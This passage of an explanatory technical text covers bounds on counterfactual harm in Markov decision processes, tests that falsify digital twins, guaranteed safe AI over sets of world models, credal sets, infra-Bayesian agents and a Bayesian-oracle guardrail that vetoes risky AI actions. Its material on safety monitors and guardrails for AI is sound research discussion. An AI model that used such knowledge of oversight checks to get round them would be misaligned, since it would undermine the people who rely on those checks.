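The two assumptions are counterfactual stability and what Lally and colleagues call counterfactual monotonicity, which is different from the monotonicity in earlier sections (that a treatment never harms anyone). Under counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that really happened is at least as likely in the counterfactual case as it ordinarily is there, and an outcome that could have happened but did not is at most as likely as it ordinarily is there.

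From state 0, the process could have moved to state 0 or state 2, but it did neither. The assumption therefore caps the counterfactual probabilities of these two states at 0.4 and 0.6. The probabilities must add up to one, so each equals its cap. In this example, the second assumption collapses the interval to a point without any help from counterfactual stability.

The Gumbel-max answer of 0.65 exceeds that cap because state 1 won the real race, which means states 0 and 2 probably did not have very short distances to run. Since those two ran at equal speeds, knowing that they lost raises the expected distance of each by the same amount. State 0 is the slower runner in the counterfactual race, so the extra distance adds more to its time, and its chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.4/1.15, or about 0.35.

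Lally and colleagues consider this unreasonable, since the real move is no reason to favour state 2. Their intuition is appealing here, but the narrowed bounds exclude the result of the Gumbel-max model, which reproduces every transition probability. If patients behaved as that model describes, the narrowed bounds would be wrong. Only the bounds without assumptions cover every causal model that fits the transition probabilities.

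The coin-flip trial, in which half of each group recovered, also shows how strong the assumptions are. With no assumptions, the treatment could have harmed anywhere from 0% to 50% of people. Counterfactual monotonicity requires that at most half of those who did not recover with the treatment would have recovered with the baseline, which lowers the upper bound to 25%. Counterfactual stability lowers it to 0%.

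### How wide the intervals are

Lally and colleagues measured the average width of the intervals in five simulated environments, using 20 recorded paths in each. Three of the environments, two grid worlds and Frozen Lake, are 4 × 4 grids in which the program must reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square or several holes. A move goes in the chosen direction 90% of the time in one grid world and 40% in the other. In Aircraft, the program controls one of two planes approaching each other.

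| Environment | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 90% | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Grid world, 40% | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

The two grid worlds differ mainly in how predictable they are. When moves usually go as intended, most real transitions have a high probability, and the intervals are narrow.

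Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are not too restrictive, because they narrow the intervals only slightly. The averages are weak evidence for this because they leave out every transition whose upper bound is zero. Counterfactual stability works by setting some upper bounds to zero, so the averages omit the transitions whose intervals it narrows most.

The sepsis bounds, with an average width of 0.14, may also be less precise than they sound, because a patient can move to many different states, most with a small probability. If the ordinary chance of death at some step is 1%, an interval from 0 to 0.14 allows for a risk 14 times as high.

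### A policy chosen for its worst case

Putting an interval on every transition probability turns the counterfactual process into an interval counterfactual Markov decision process. Lally and colleagues look for the policy with the highest guaranteed expected reward. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it calculates the lowest expected reward from there on that the intervals allow, and in each state it picks the action with the highest such value. They prove that every valid choice of probabilities within the intervals corresponds to some admissible causal model, so the worst case is possible under the assumptions.

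In another small example, state 0 earns nothing, state 1 earns 2 and state 2 earns 1. Starting from state 0, action A is better than action B on average. But suppose somebody took A and stayed in state 0, which had a 10% chance. Under the same background state, A would have the same result and earn nothing. B has only an 8% chance of leading to state 0, so it would do so in at most 80% of the background states in which A does. In the other 20% or more, B would earn at least 1. The guaranteed expected reward is therefore 0.2 for B and 0 for A, so the robust policy picks B. This conclusion doesn't depend on either of the two assumptions.

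The next table compares the robust policy with one that is optimal under the Gumbel-max model. It gives each policy's expected total reward under the least favourable admissible causal model, averaged over 100 recorded paths.

| Environment | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 90% | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, 40% | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
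| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was certain to score higher, because it maximises exactly this quantity. The size of the gap is more informative, and for sepsis it is about 1,750. A longer version of *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives the rewards at each step of the sepsis simulation, which run from −1,000 if the patient dies to 1,000 if the hospital discharges them. The gap is therefore almost as large as the difference between death and discharge at one step.

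The longer version also reports what happens on another 100 paths when the analyst drops both assumptions. The guaranteed reward for sepsis falls only from 1,640 to 1,630, while for Aircraft it falls from −104 to −187. A developer working on the sepsis problem could therefore drop two untestable assumptions and still guarantee almost the same reward.

In a separate comparison, Lally and colleagues measured the lowest total reward on any single simulated path. For each of three recorded paths per environment, they sampled 200 causal models and simulated 10,000 paths in each. For a sepsis patient whose real treatment was only slightly worse than the best possible, the published table gives a lowest reward of −5,980 for the robust policy and 8,000 for the Gumbel-max policy. The table must contain a misprint, because according to the text the robust policy's lowest reward is never below the Gumbel-max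 policy's, and the robust policy did better on this path in particular. The second figure is probably −8,000. On a recorded path where the patient did badly, the lowest rewards are −7,150 for the robust policy and −9,050 for the Gumbel-max policy. All these figures are inner approximations, since an unsampled model or path could be worse.

The −5,980 also shows that a good guaranteed average does not rule out serious counterfactual harm. Some simulated patients did very badly under the robust policy even though the real patient's treatment had gone fairly well. To bound harm directly, an analyst could replace the rewards with 1 for death and 0 otherwise, and find the highest expected value that the intervals allow for each patient who survived. Adding up these values and dividing by the total number of patients, including those who died, gives an upper bound on the share who survived under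 the doctors' treatment but would have died under the program's.

Building the interval process for sepsis with the formulas took about 11 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for the Gumbel-max process. Across the five environments, the formulas were 4 to 251 times faster.

### When the transition probabilities come from data

These bounds assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly. That is reasonable for a simulator, but a hospital can only estimate them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti removed this assumption in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026).

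They estimate each transition probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval, the method that Nazeri and colleagues used for harmful answers from language models. They set the individual confidence levels high enough to give, for example, 90% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once. They then compute the counterfactual bounds from the least favourable values within these intervals, and prove that the 90% confidence carries over to the whole counterfactual process. The analyst still has to know which transitions are possible.

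In the blood pressure example, suppose the risk under the doctors' treatment is estimated at 20% but could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, and the risk under the program is estimated at 10% but could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. The upper bound q/p then rises from 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to 0.13/0.15, or about 0.87. When the event that actually happened was rare, a small error in its probability changes the bound a lot.

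More data reduces this part of the uncertainty. In the 90% grid world, Lally and colleagues took 100 paths recorded under a suboptimal policy, bounded the total reward an optimal policy would have earned on each, and averaged the bounds.

| Simulated paths used to estimate the probabilities | Average bounds on reward | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 to 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 to 392 | 164 |
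| 1,000,000 | 241 to 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 to 387 | 138 |

The last 138 points of width come from not knowing the causal model, and no amount of data can remove them. But they matter only for questions about particular paths. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the optimal policy's average reward, which is 333, without a counterfactual.

All four intervals contain 333, which Lally and colleagues take as evidence that the method is valid. This is a useful check on the calculations, but it cannot support one causal model over another, because the models differ only in what they imply for individual patients. In the earlier paper, the Gumbel-max model passed a similar test, as any model with the right transition probabilities would if the analyst used enough paths.

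The follow-up paper also examines how few actions would have had to change to guarantee a better result. On one grid-world path that ended in a fire, changing one action avoids the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reaches the goal. With two changed actions, more than 60% of counterfactual paths reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimates how many changes are necessary. A hospital reviewing a death could make the same mistake and conclude that changing one dose would have saved the patient.

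### When doctors know more than the records show

Both papers also assume no unobserved confounding. In a real hospital, a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient is frail could influence the choice of treatment and so bias the estimated transition probabilities.

The models also draw a new background state at every step, independent of the earlier ones. An infection that resists an antibiotic today will usually resist it tomorrow, so for this independence to hold, the recorded state would have to include resistance. Otherwise the model treats resistance as a new chance event at each step.

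Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors can influence the doctors' choices, much as Tan's sensitivity model does for a single decision. Over a series of decisions, the possible distortions multiply. If hidden factors can distort the weight an analyst gives a patient by a factor of 1.5 at each of ten steps, the total distortion can reach a factor of about 58. Namkoong and colleagues show that even slight confounding at every step can badly bias the estimated value of a policy.

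The bounds become useful under the assumption that hidden factors affect only one of the decisions. This could be realistic if, for example, a doctor makes the first choice after examining the patient in person and bases later ones on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, the bounds overturned some conclusions of standard methods and confirmed others. A hospital would have to defend both the assumption that hidden factors affect only one decision and the cap on their influence.

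Bellot and Chiappa, in *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding* (2024), need no cap. Let Y be an outcome scored from 0 to 1, and let π̄ be the probability that the new policy would have chosen all the actions the doctors really took. Then the average outcome under the new policy lies between

E[Y π̄] and 1 − E[(1 − Y) π̄],

where E is the average over recorded patients. Subtracting one from the other gives a width of 1 − E[π̄].

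If the policy is deterministic, π̄ is 1 for patients whose actual treatment matched it throughout and 0 for everyone else. As in Manski's no-assumption intervals, the missing outcomes of the unmatched patients could take any value, so the width of the interval is the share of patients whose treatment differed from the policy at least once.

These intervals become very wide when treatment involves a long series of decisions. Suppose there are ten steps, and at each one the doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with the policy, independent of the other steps. Then only 35% of patients get the treatment the policy would have chosen at every step, and the interval's width is 0.65. If the doctors agree half the time, the width is 0.999.

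A causal diagram can narrow the interval by showing which decisions are free of confounding. Suppose there are two decisions, and the doctors agree with the policy half the time on each, independently. The interval's width is then 0.75. If the diagram shows that recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both the second decision and the outcome, the analyst can reweight the patients to correct for that confounding. Only the first decision then adds to the width, which falls to 0.5. Bellot and Chiappa give an algorithm that looks for such corrections in any diagram. Its bounds are always valid but may not be the narrowest available, because different valid formulas can apply to the same diagram.

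### Using bounds to refute a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulator that predicts how a real patient or machine would respond to different actions. Bounds calculated in a simulator apply to real patients only if the simulator predicts those patients' responses correctly. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, argue that researchers cannot use hospital records to prove that a twin is correct without an assumption such as no unobserved confounding. But they can use the records to prove a twin wrong, even when hidden factors influenced the doctors' decisions.

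Their method compares the twin's predictions with bounds like those for a policy. Suppose 30% of patients received a series of treatments, and their average outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.6. If every patient had received that series, the average would have been at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and at most 0.18 + 0.7 = 0.88. This gives two hypotheses to test, that the twin's average prediction is at least 0.18 and that it is at most 0.88. A twin whose average prediction is 0.95 fails the second, and no hidden factor could explain the failure. A statistical test also has to allow for sampling error and for the number of hypotheses.

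Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body, using intensive-care records of sepsis patients from the MIMIC-III database. They refuted some of the simulator's predictions. Each refuted prediction concerns a particular measurement and series of treatments, so the developers know where to look for the fault.

A twin that predicts 0.5 in the example would pass both tests even if the true average were 0.2. The tests are weakest for treatments that doctors rarely use. If only 2% of patients received a series of treatments, the interval is 0.98 wide, so the records can refute almost no prediction about that series.

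## Guaranteed safe AI with sets of world models

A digital twin can pass every test that hospital records allow and still be wrong about patients. A safety guarantee proved in a single simulator can fail for the same reason. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows a guarantee to cover many world models at once.

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a name for a family of proposals that includes ARIA's original programme. Each proposal, like the gatekeeper, combines a world model, a specification and a verifier that proves or estimates how well the AI meets the specification in that model.

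### One model, a set or a distribution

Suppose a specification limits the probability of harm to 0.0001, and engineers have three world models that they cannot choose between.

| World model | Probability of harm | Weight, if anyone assigns one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 90% |
| B | 0.00006 | 9% |
| C | 0.0004 | 1% |

If the guarantee refers only to model A, the AI passes. If it refers to the set of all three, the AI fails, because the probability of harm in model C is four times the limit. If it refers to a distribution over the models, a verifier can take the weighted average of the three probabilities, which is about 0.000027, so the AI passes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) develops a more cautious way to use such weights.

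A guarantee over a set of world models has the same logical form as a bound on counterfactual harm, because both must hold for every model in a class 𝓜. For example, the AI controller that passes under the overlap model would not get a guarantee over a set that also contained the separation model.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to be an outer approximation, meaning that it errs on the side of including too much. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, causal models that experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics are at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That requirement is too strict for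 counterfactual harm, because almost any action would, in some possible world, hurt somebody who would otherwise have been safe.

### People as sets of possibilities

Many world models must include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing the ways each person might behave, without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour on the list.

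For example, suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian might wait, walk or run. The probability of a collision is 0 if the pedestrian waits, 0.00001 if they walk and 0.00008 if they run. The car meets a limit of 0.0001 whatever the pedestrian does, so nobody has to estimate how often people run.

This also protects the guarantee against changes in behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them. Frequencies measured in early test drives would then be out of date, but a list that included aggressive driving would still be valid.

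The list can get long because the verifier has to cover every combination of behaviours. Ten pedestrians with three options each have 59,049 combinations. Someone must also decide which behaviours to leave out. Hardly any car that moves at a useful speed will pass if the list includes jumping in front of the car at the last moment, but if that behaviour is left out, the guarantee doesn't cover people who jump.

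### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means the set includes its boundary. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of the foundational theory for reasoning with such sets.

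*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the idea with an urn from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each green or blue, in unknown proportion.

| Colour drawn | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1 |

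Most people would rather bet on red than on green or on blue. No single distribution can justify both preferences, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3. A credal set can justify them, since only red has a guaranteed chance of 1/3.

The set contains more information than the separate intervals. Either green or blue can have a probability of 2/3, but not both. An analyst who kept only the two intervals would lose this constraint and might calculate bounds that are too wide.

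The coin-flip trial in which half of each group recovered also defines a credal set, and its sharp bounds of 0 and 0.5 are the lower and upper probabilities of harm.

### Combining chance with unknown choices

A world model has to combine ordinary chance with unknowns of this kind over many steps. Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA suggested using the convex powerset of distributions, which means that each step of the model takes the current state and returns a convex set of distributions over what happens next. Dalrymple argues that probability alone is not enough because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, not even a uniform one. *noDice* (2026) describes a programming language that works in this way. Its unknown coin flip represents every probability of heads from 0 to 1.

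With plain convex sets, however, the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose there is a fair coin flip and a yes-or-no choice that nobody can assign a probability to. "Yes" always gives a red ball. "No" gives a green ball after heads and a blue ball after tails. A bet pays £1 on green and loses £1 on blue. If the choice comes before the flip, green and blue are equally likely whatever the choice, so the bet is worth exactly zero. If the choice comes after the flip, it might depend on how the coin landed, and the bet could be worth anything from −£0.50 to £0.50.

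In his thesis, Dalrymple asked for a version in which the order doesn't matter, and suggested using variable names. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) developed one in *Compositional imprecise probability*. Each unknown choice gets a name, and two steps share a choice exactly when they use the same name. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the resulting sets are never larger than those from the older method, and are sometimes smaller.

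Names matter a great deal for counterfactual harm. Suppose a driver might pull out in front of a cyclist. If the driver does, the cyclist gets hurt whether the AI controlling the traffic lights acts or does nothing. If these two cases share the driver's choice, the AI's counterfactual harm is zero. If each case has its own choice, the driver might pull out only when the AI acts, so the upper bound on that harm is 1.

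Sharing the choice is a cross-world assumption, and it would be wrong if the lights affected the driver's choice. A careful modeller would instead list the ways the driver might react to each setting of the lights. Balke and Pearl used the same method when they sorted patients into types.

Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper turns the theory into a working language with three ways to calculate bounds. Trying every combination of extreme values gives exact bounds, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional unknown. Interval arithmetic is faster and gives an outer approximation. A gradient search adjusts the unknown probabilities step by step to make the result worse, but it can stop too early, so it gives only an inner approximation.

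One of their examples shows why this matters. A robot crosses a road in two moves, scoring 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. The chance that it advances on each move is between 0.5 and 0.8. They report a worst expected score of 4.5 from the gradient search. But if both chances are 0.5 and the robot never moves backwards, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of −2.5. The true worst score is therefore at most −2.5, so the published figure must be a mistake.

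### Causal models as credal networks

So far a modeller has chosen the credal sets, but they can also come from data. A credal network is a Bayesian network in which sets of distributions replace the single probability tables. In *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020) prove that a structural causal model with known equations but unknown background probabilities translates exactly into such a network.

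As in the cholesterol trial, the data give linear equations that the probabilities of the background states must satisfy. In the paper's simplest example, a background factor has three states. The first produces one outcome, which occurs a third of the time, and the second and third produce the other outcome. The first state must therefore have probability 1/3, while the other two share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn.

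Standard algorithms for credal networks can then answer causal and counterfactual questions, although large networks usually need approximate ones.

The translation preserves any assumption hidden in the equations. Another of the paper's examples has five background states. Read as a drug trial, it has recovery rates of 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without it. The share harmed is zero at all four corner points of the credal set because no background state makes a person recover only without treatment. Adding such a state would widen the interval for harm to between 0 and 0.4. An auditor therefore has to check both the probabilities and which background states the equations allow.

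For guaranteed safe AI, the translation means one network could hold both kinds of set. A hospital's world model might use a credal set derived from a trial for patients' responses, and a modeller's list for how nurses react to an alarm.

### How uncertainty builds up over time

A narrow interval for one step can become useless over many steps. In a simpler version of Liell-Cock and Staton's robot example, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot needs two successes to reach its goal, so the probability that it gets there in two moves is between 0.36 and 0.81, which widens the interval from 0.30 to 0.45. If it needed ten successes in a row, the probability would be between 0.006 and 0.35, so we could guarantee only that it is at least 0.006.

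Errors in the world model build up in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most e at each step. If a proof shows that the AI is safe in the model, then it is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The next table uses e = 10⁻⁶ and one step per second.

| Running time | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
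| 100 seconds | 100 | 0.9999 |
| One hour | 3,600 | 0.996 |
| One day | 86,400 | 0.917 |
| One week | 604,800 | 0.546 |
| One year | 31,536,000 | 0.00000000000002 |

After 100 seconds, model error alone could reach ARIA's example limit of 10⁻⁴, and after a year the guarantee is useless. To keep the total below 10⁻⁴ for a year, e would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹². Showing this by testing alone, with the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier for language models, would take about 37,000 years of error-free tests at one per second.

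The formula is pessimistic in two ways. It counts every error in the model as a safety failure, although most errors would probably hurt nobody. It also treats each step as a new chance to fail. If the model is wrong because it leaves out some mechanism, it may be wrong at every step or at none. In that case, the probability of any error in a year could be as low as one in a million. A developer who wanted to rely on this lower probability would have to show that the errors cluster.

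A better remedy is to detect errors while the system is running. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and backup controllers that rely on weaker assumptions. Then only errors that the monitors miss or detect too late count towards e.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated and chaotic to model accurately enough.

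"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" first proposes that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This keeps the guarantee true but not necessarily useful. As with the Utah records, a valid interval can be too wide to show even whether an action does good or harm.

They also argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such an AI to be dangerous should be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because carrying out a plan only requires finding one way that works, which is easier than ruling out every accident.

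Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Testing, for example, relies on deployment resembling the tests. This is right, and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be strong enough to prove anything useful about a hospital or a city.

In the new ARIA thesis, Ammann describes models with imprecise probabilities as part of the frontier that the programme hopes to reach. For scientific modelling, where causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

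### Infra-Bayesianism

The methods above check an AI against a set of models. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of how an AI could learn and act using such sets. Dalrymple's thesis notes that Kosoy and Appel arrived at almost the same mathematical structure as researchers working on programming languages. ARIA funds projects led by Kosoy and by Staton.

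A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability to every possible course of events. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight, called a prior, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict well. The standard guarantees for such agents require the true environment to be on the list. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this implausible, since the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. If the true environment is missing from the list, the agent can become confident in a false hypothesis.

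In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set. It can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, for example by specifying how often a valve fails but nothing about the weather. The true environment then only has to lie in one of the sets. The agent can assign weights to different hypotheses but not to the members of a set. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

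Learning from observations requires some care under this rule. Suppose an agent considers two models, A and B, and in both a signal is equally likely to be green or red. If the signal is green, the agent earns 10 in model A and 0 in model B. If it is red, the agent must choose between a cautious action, which earns 3 in either model, and a bold one, which earns 0 in A and 6 in B.

| Plan for a red signal | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Worst case |
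|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bold | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Before the signal, the bold plan is better. But if the agent sees red and then considers only what can still happen, the cautious action guarantees 3 and the bold one guarantees 0, so the agent would abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by retaining the value each model assigned to the case that didn't occur. For model A, it retains a value of 5 for the green signal, and the agent still chooses the bold action.

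This consistency could be uncomfortable in medicine. If the reward were patients' health, the agent would take a risk with the patient who got the red signal partly because other patients would have done well in a case that did not happen.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, defines what an infra-Bayesian agent can learn in terms of infra-regret. Infra-regret is the gap between the agent's worst-case loss under a hypothesis and the smallest worst-case loss any policy could achieve under it. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes infra-regret approach zero for every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

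The promise is that in the long run the agent will do about as well as the best guarantee that the true hypothesis allows. That may be much worse than the best result possible in the real environment. The promise fails if the environment contains traps (mistakes the agent can never undo) that the agent can't identify in advance. Many of the harms that a safety guarantee should prevent are traps.

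### Testing infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first experiments with a working infra-Bayesian agent that learns by trial and error. Most of their tests use a two-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay out with different probabilities. They first gave the agent a single probability distribution with no unknowns, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

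In the next test, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly adversarial process sets new probabilities before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than it would with the other arm. An agent that always pulls arm 1 could earn 0.5 less.

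The Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one corner of the range, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, so the test shows only that a Bayesian agent can do worse if its prior is bad.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. But the agent was given the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so this test involved no learning and no sets of models.

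The most informative experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. Each Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table compares agents that always choose the arm they currently rate higher. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

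| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, where the largest possible regret is 40, it gives up about 39 points in a typical run, so it pulls the worse arm almost every time. It does this to avoid a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of roughly 15 points.

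Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the catastrophe is. A hospital might accept the trade if −1,000 stands for a death, but the agent is too cautious if that number already measures how bad the outcome is.

The word "outperform" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the worst case. The experiments use small sets of hypotheses, and decisions don't affect later ones. The agent's regret also grows in proportion to time, so the results don't yet demonstrate the learning guarantees in the theory.

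### Predicting an AI from its past behaviour

A set of models can also describe uncertainty about the AI itself. Suppose an AI acts as if it had a world model, but nobody can read that model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can work out about the AI's choices in a new setting. They assume that the AI picks the action with the highest expected utility under its model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of each action in the old setting.

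In the paper's example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the old setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The new patients also take a second drug that brings everyone to that blood pressure. The observer knows what happened to the 40%, but not what the AI's model predicts for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure.

As with the Utah records, the observer can fill in the missing outcomes with the best and worst cases. Patients who had that blood pressure and did well made up 40% of the total under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. In the new setting, the AI's model must predict a success rate between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. Treatment 1's rate minus treatment 0's is between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

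The interval narrows when the new setting resembles the old one. Suppose instead that 90% of the old patients had that blood pressure, and that the share of all patients who both had it and did well was 72% under treatment 1 and 45% under treatment 0. The predicted success rate would then be 72% to 82% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour can never rule out any choice.

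They also relax the assumption that the AI's model is exactly right about the old setting. Allowing its probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 in total lowers the worst-case difference from −0.4 to −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and from −0.8 to −0.88 for the reverse. They found the new values by sampling, which gives only inner approximations. Moving 0.1 of the probability in the least favourable direction lowers the differences further, to −0.6 and −0.9.

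Behaviour provides even less information about whether the AI's decisions are fair according to its model. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of fairness, based on how much a person's expected outcome would change if they belonged to a different group. The interval for this change has width 1 and contains zero, whatever the AI does.

Bellot and colleagues also give bounds on counterfactual harm, but the published formula doesn't match their definition. It bounds the share of people who would do well under both actions. If an action hurt everybody and the baseline hurt nobody, the formula would put the harm at exactly 0, when it is really 1. The correct bounds are the simple ones for a drug trial, so an observer who watches the AI choose learns no more about the harm its model predicts than they could from the success rates of the two actions. Bellot and colleagues see their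 results as support for designing or inferring AI systems' world models instead of relying on behaviour alone.

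## A Bayesian oracle that vetoes risky actions

A guarantee over a set of world models must hold for every model in the set, so one far-fetched model can block it, as model C did in the earlier example despite a weight of only 1%. The alternative is to weight the models by how well they predict the evidence, drop the implausible ones and act cautiously given the rest.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio with Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and others, proposes a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI is considering and vetoes it if the probability of harm might be above a limit. Several theories may fit the data, and nobody knows which is right. The guardrail discards theories that the evidence has made implausible, then uses the highest estimate of harm from those that remain. As long as the correct theory is among them,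 this estimate cannot be too low. Going with the majority could underestimate the harm, because the incorrect theories may outnumber the correct one.

### Weighing theories by evidence

A theory here is a Bayesian hypothesis that also assigns a probability of harm to each possible action. After an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the results so they add up to one, which gives the posterior weights.

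Suppose a valve fails on 1% of uses under one theory and on 10% under another, and each theory has a prior weight of 0.5. After 20 uses without a failure, the 10% theory has a weight of 0.13. The weighted average failure rate is then about 2.2%, while the cautious estimate is still 10%. After 100 uses without a failure, the weight of the 10% theory is about 0.00007, and a guardrail could reasonably ignore it.

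### A bound for independent data

Apart from technical conditions on the space of observations, the first theorem has four requirements.

- The theories can be listed one by one, though the list may be infinite.
- The true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero.
- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- No two theories on the list give the same probabilities to all observations.

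Under these conditions, Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem implies that the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the largest product. From some point on, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability.

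To prove the bound, let w\* and h\* be the weight and harm probability of the true theory, and w and h those of the theory the guardrail picks. Once the true theory has the largest weight, w\*h is at least wh. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, so wh is at least w\*h\*. Therefore w\*h ≥ w\*h\*, and dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

The theorem does not show when that point comes. If the valve fails on 10% of uses, it still has a 4% chance of working 30 times in a row. The guardrail would then pick the 1% theory, and its bound would be ten times too low.

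### A bound for data that depend on earlier actions

What an AI observes usually depends on what it has done, so its observations are not independent. The second theorem drops the last two conditions but still requires a list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior weight P\* above zero.

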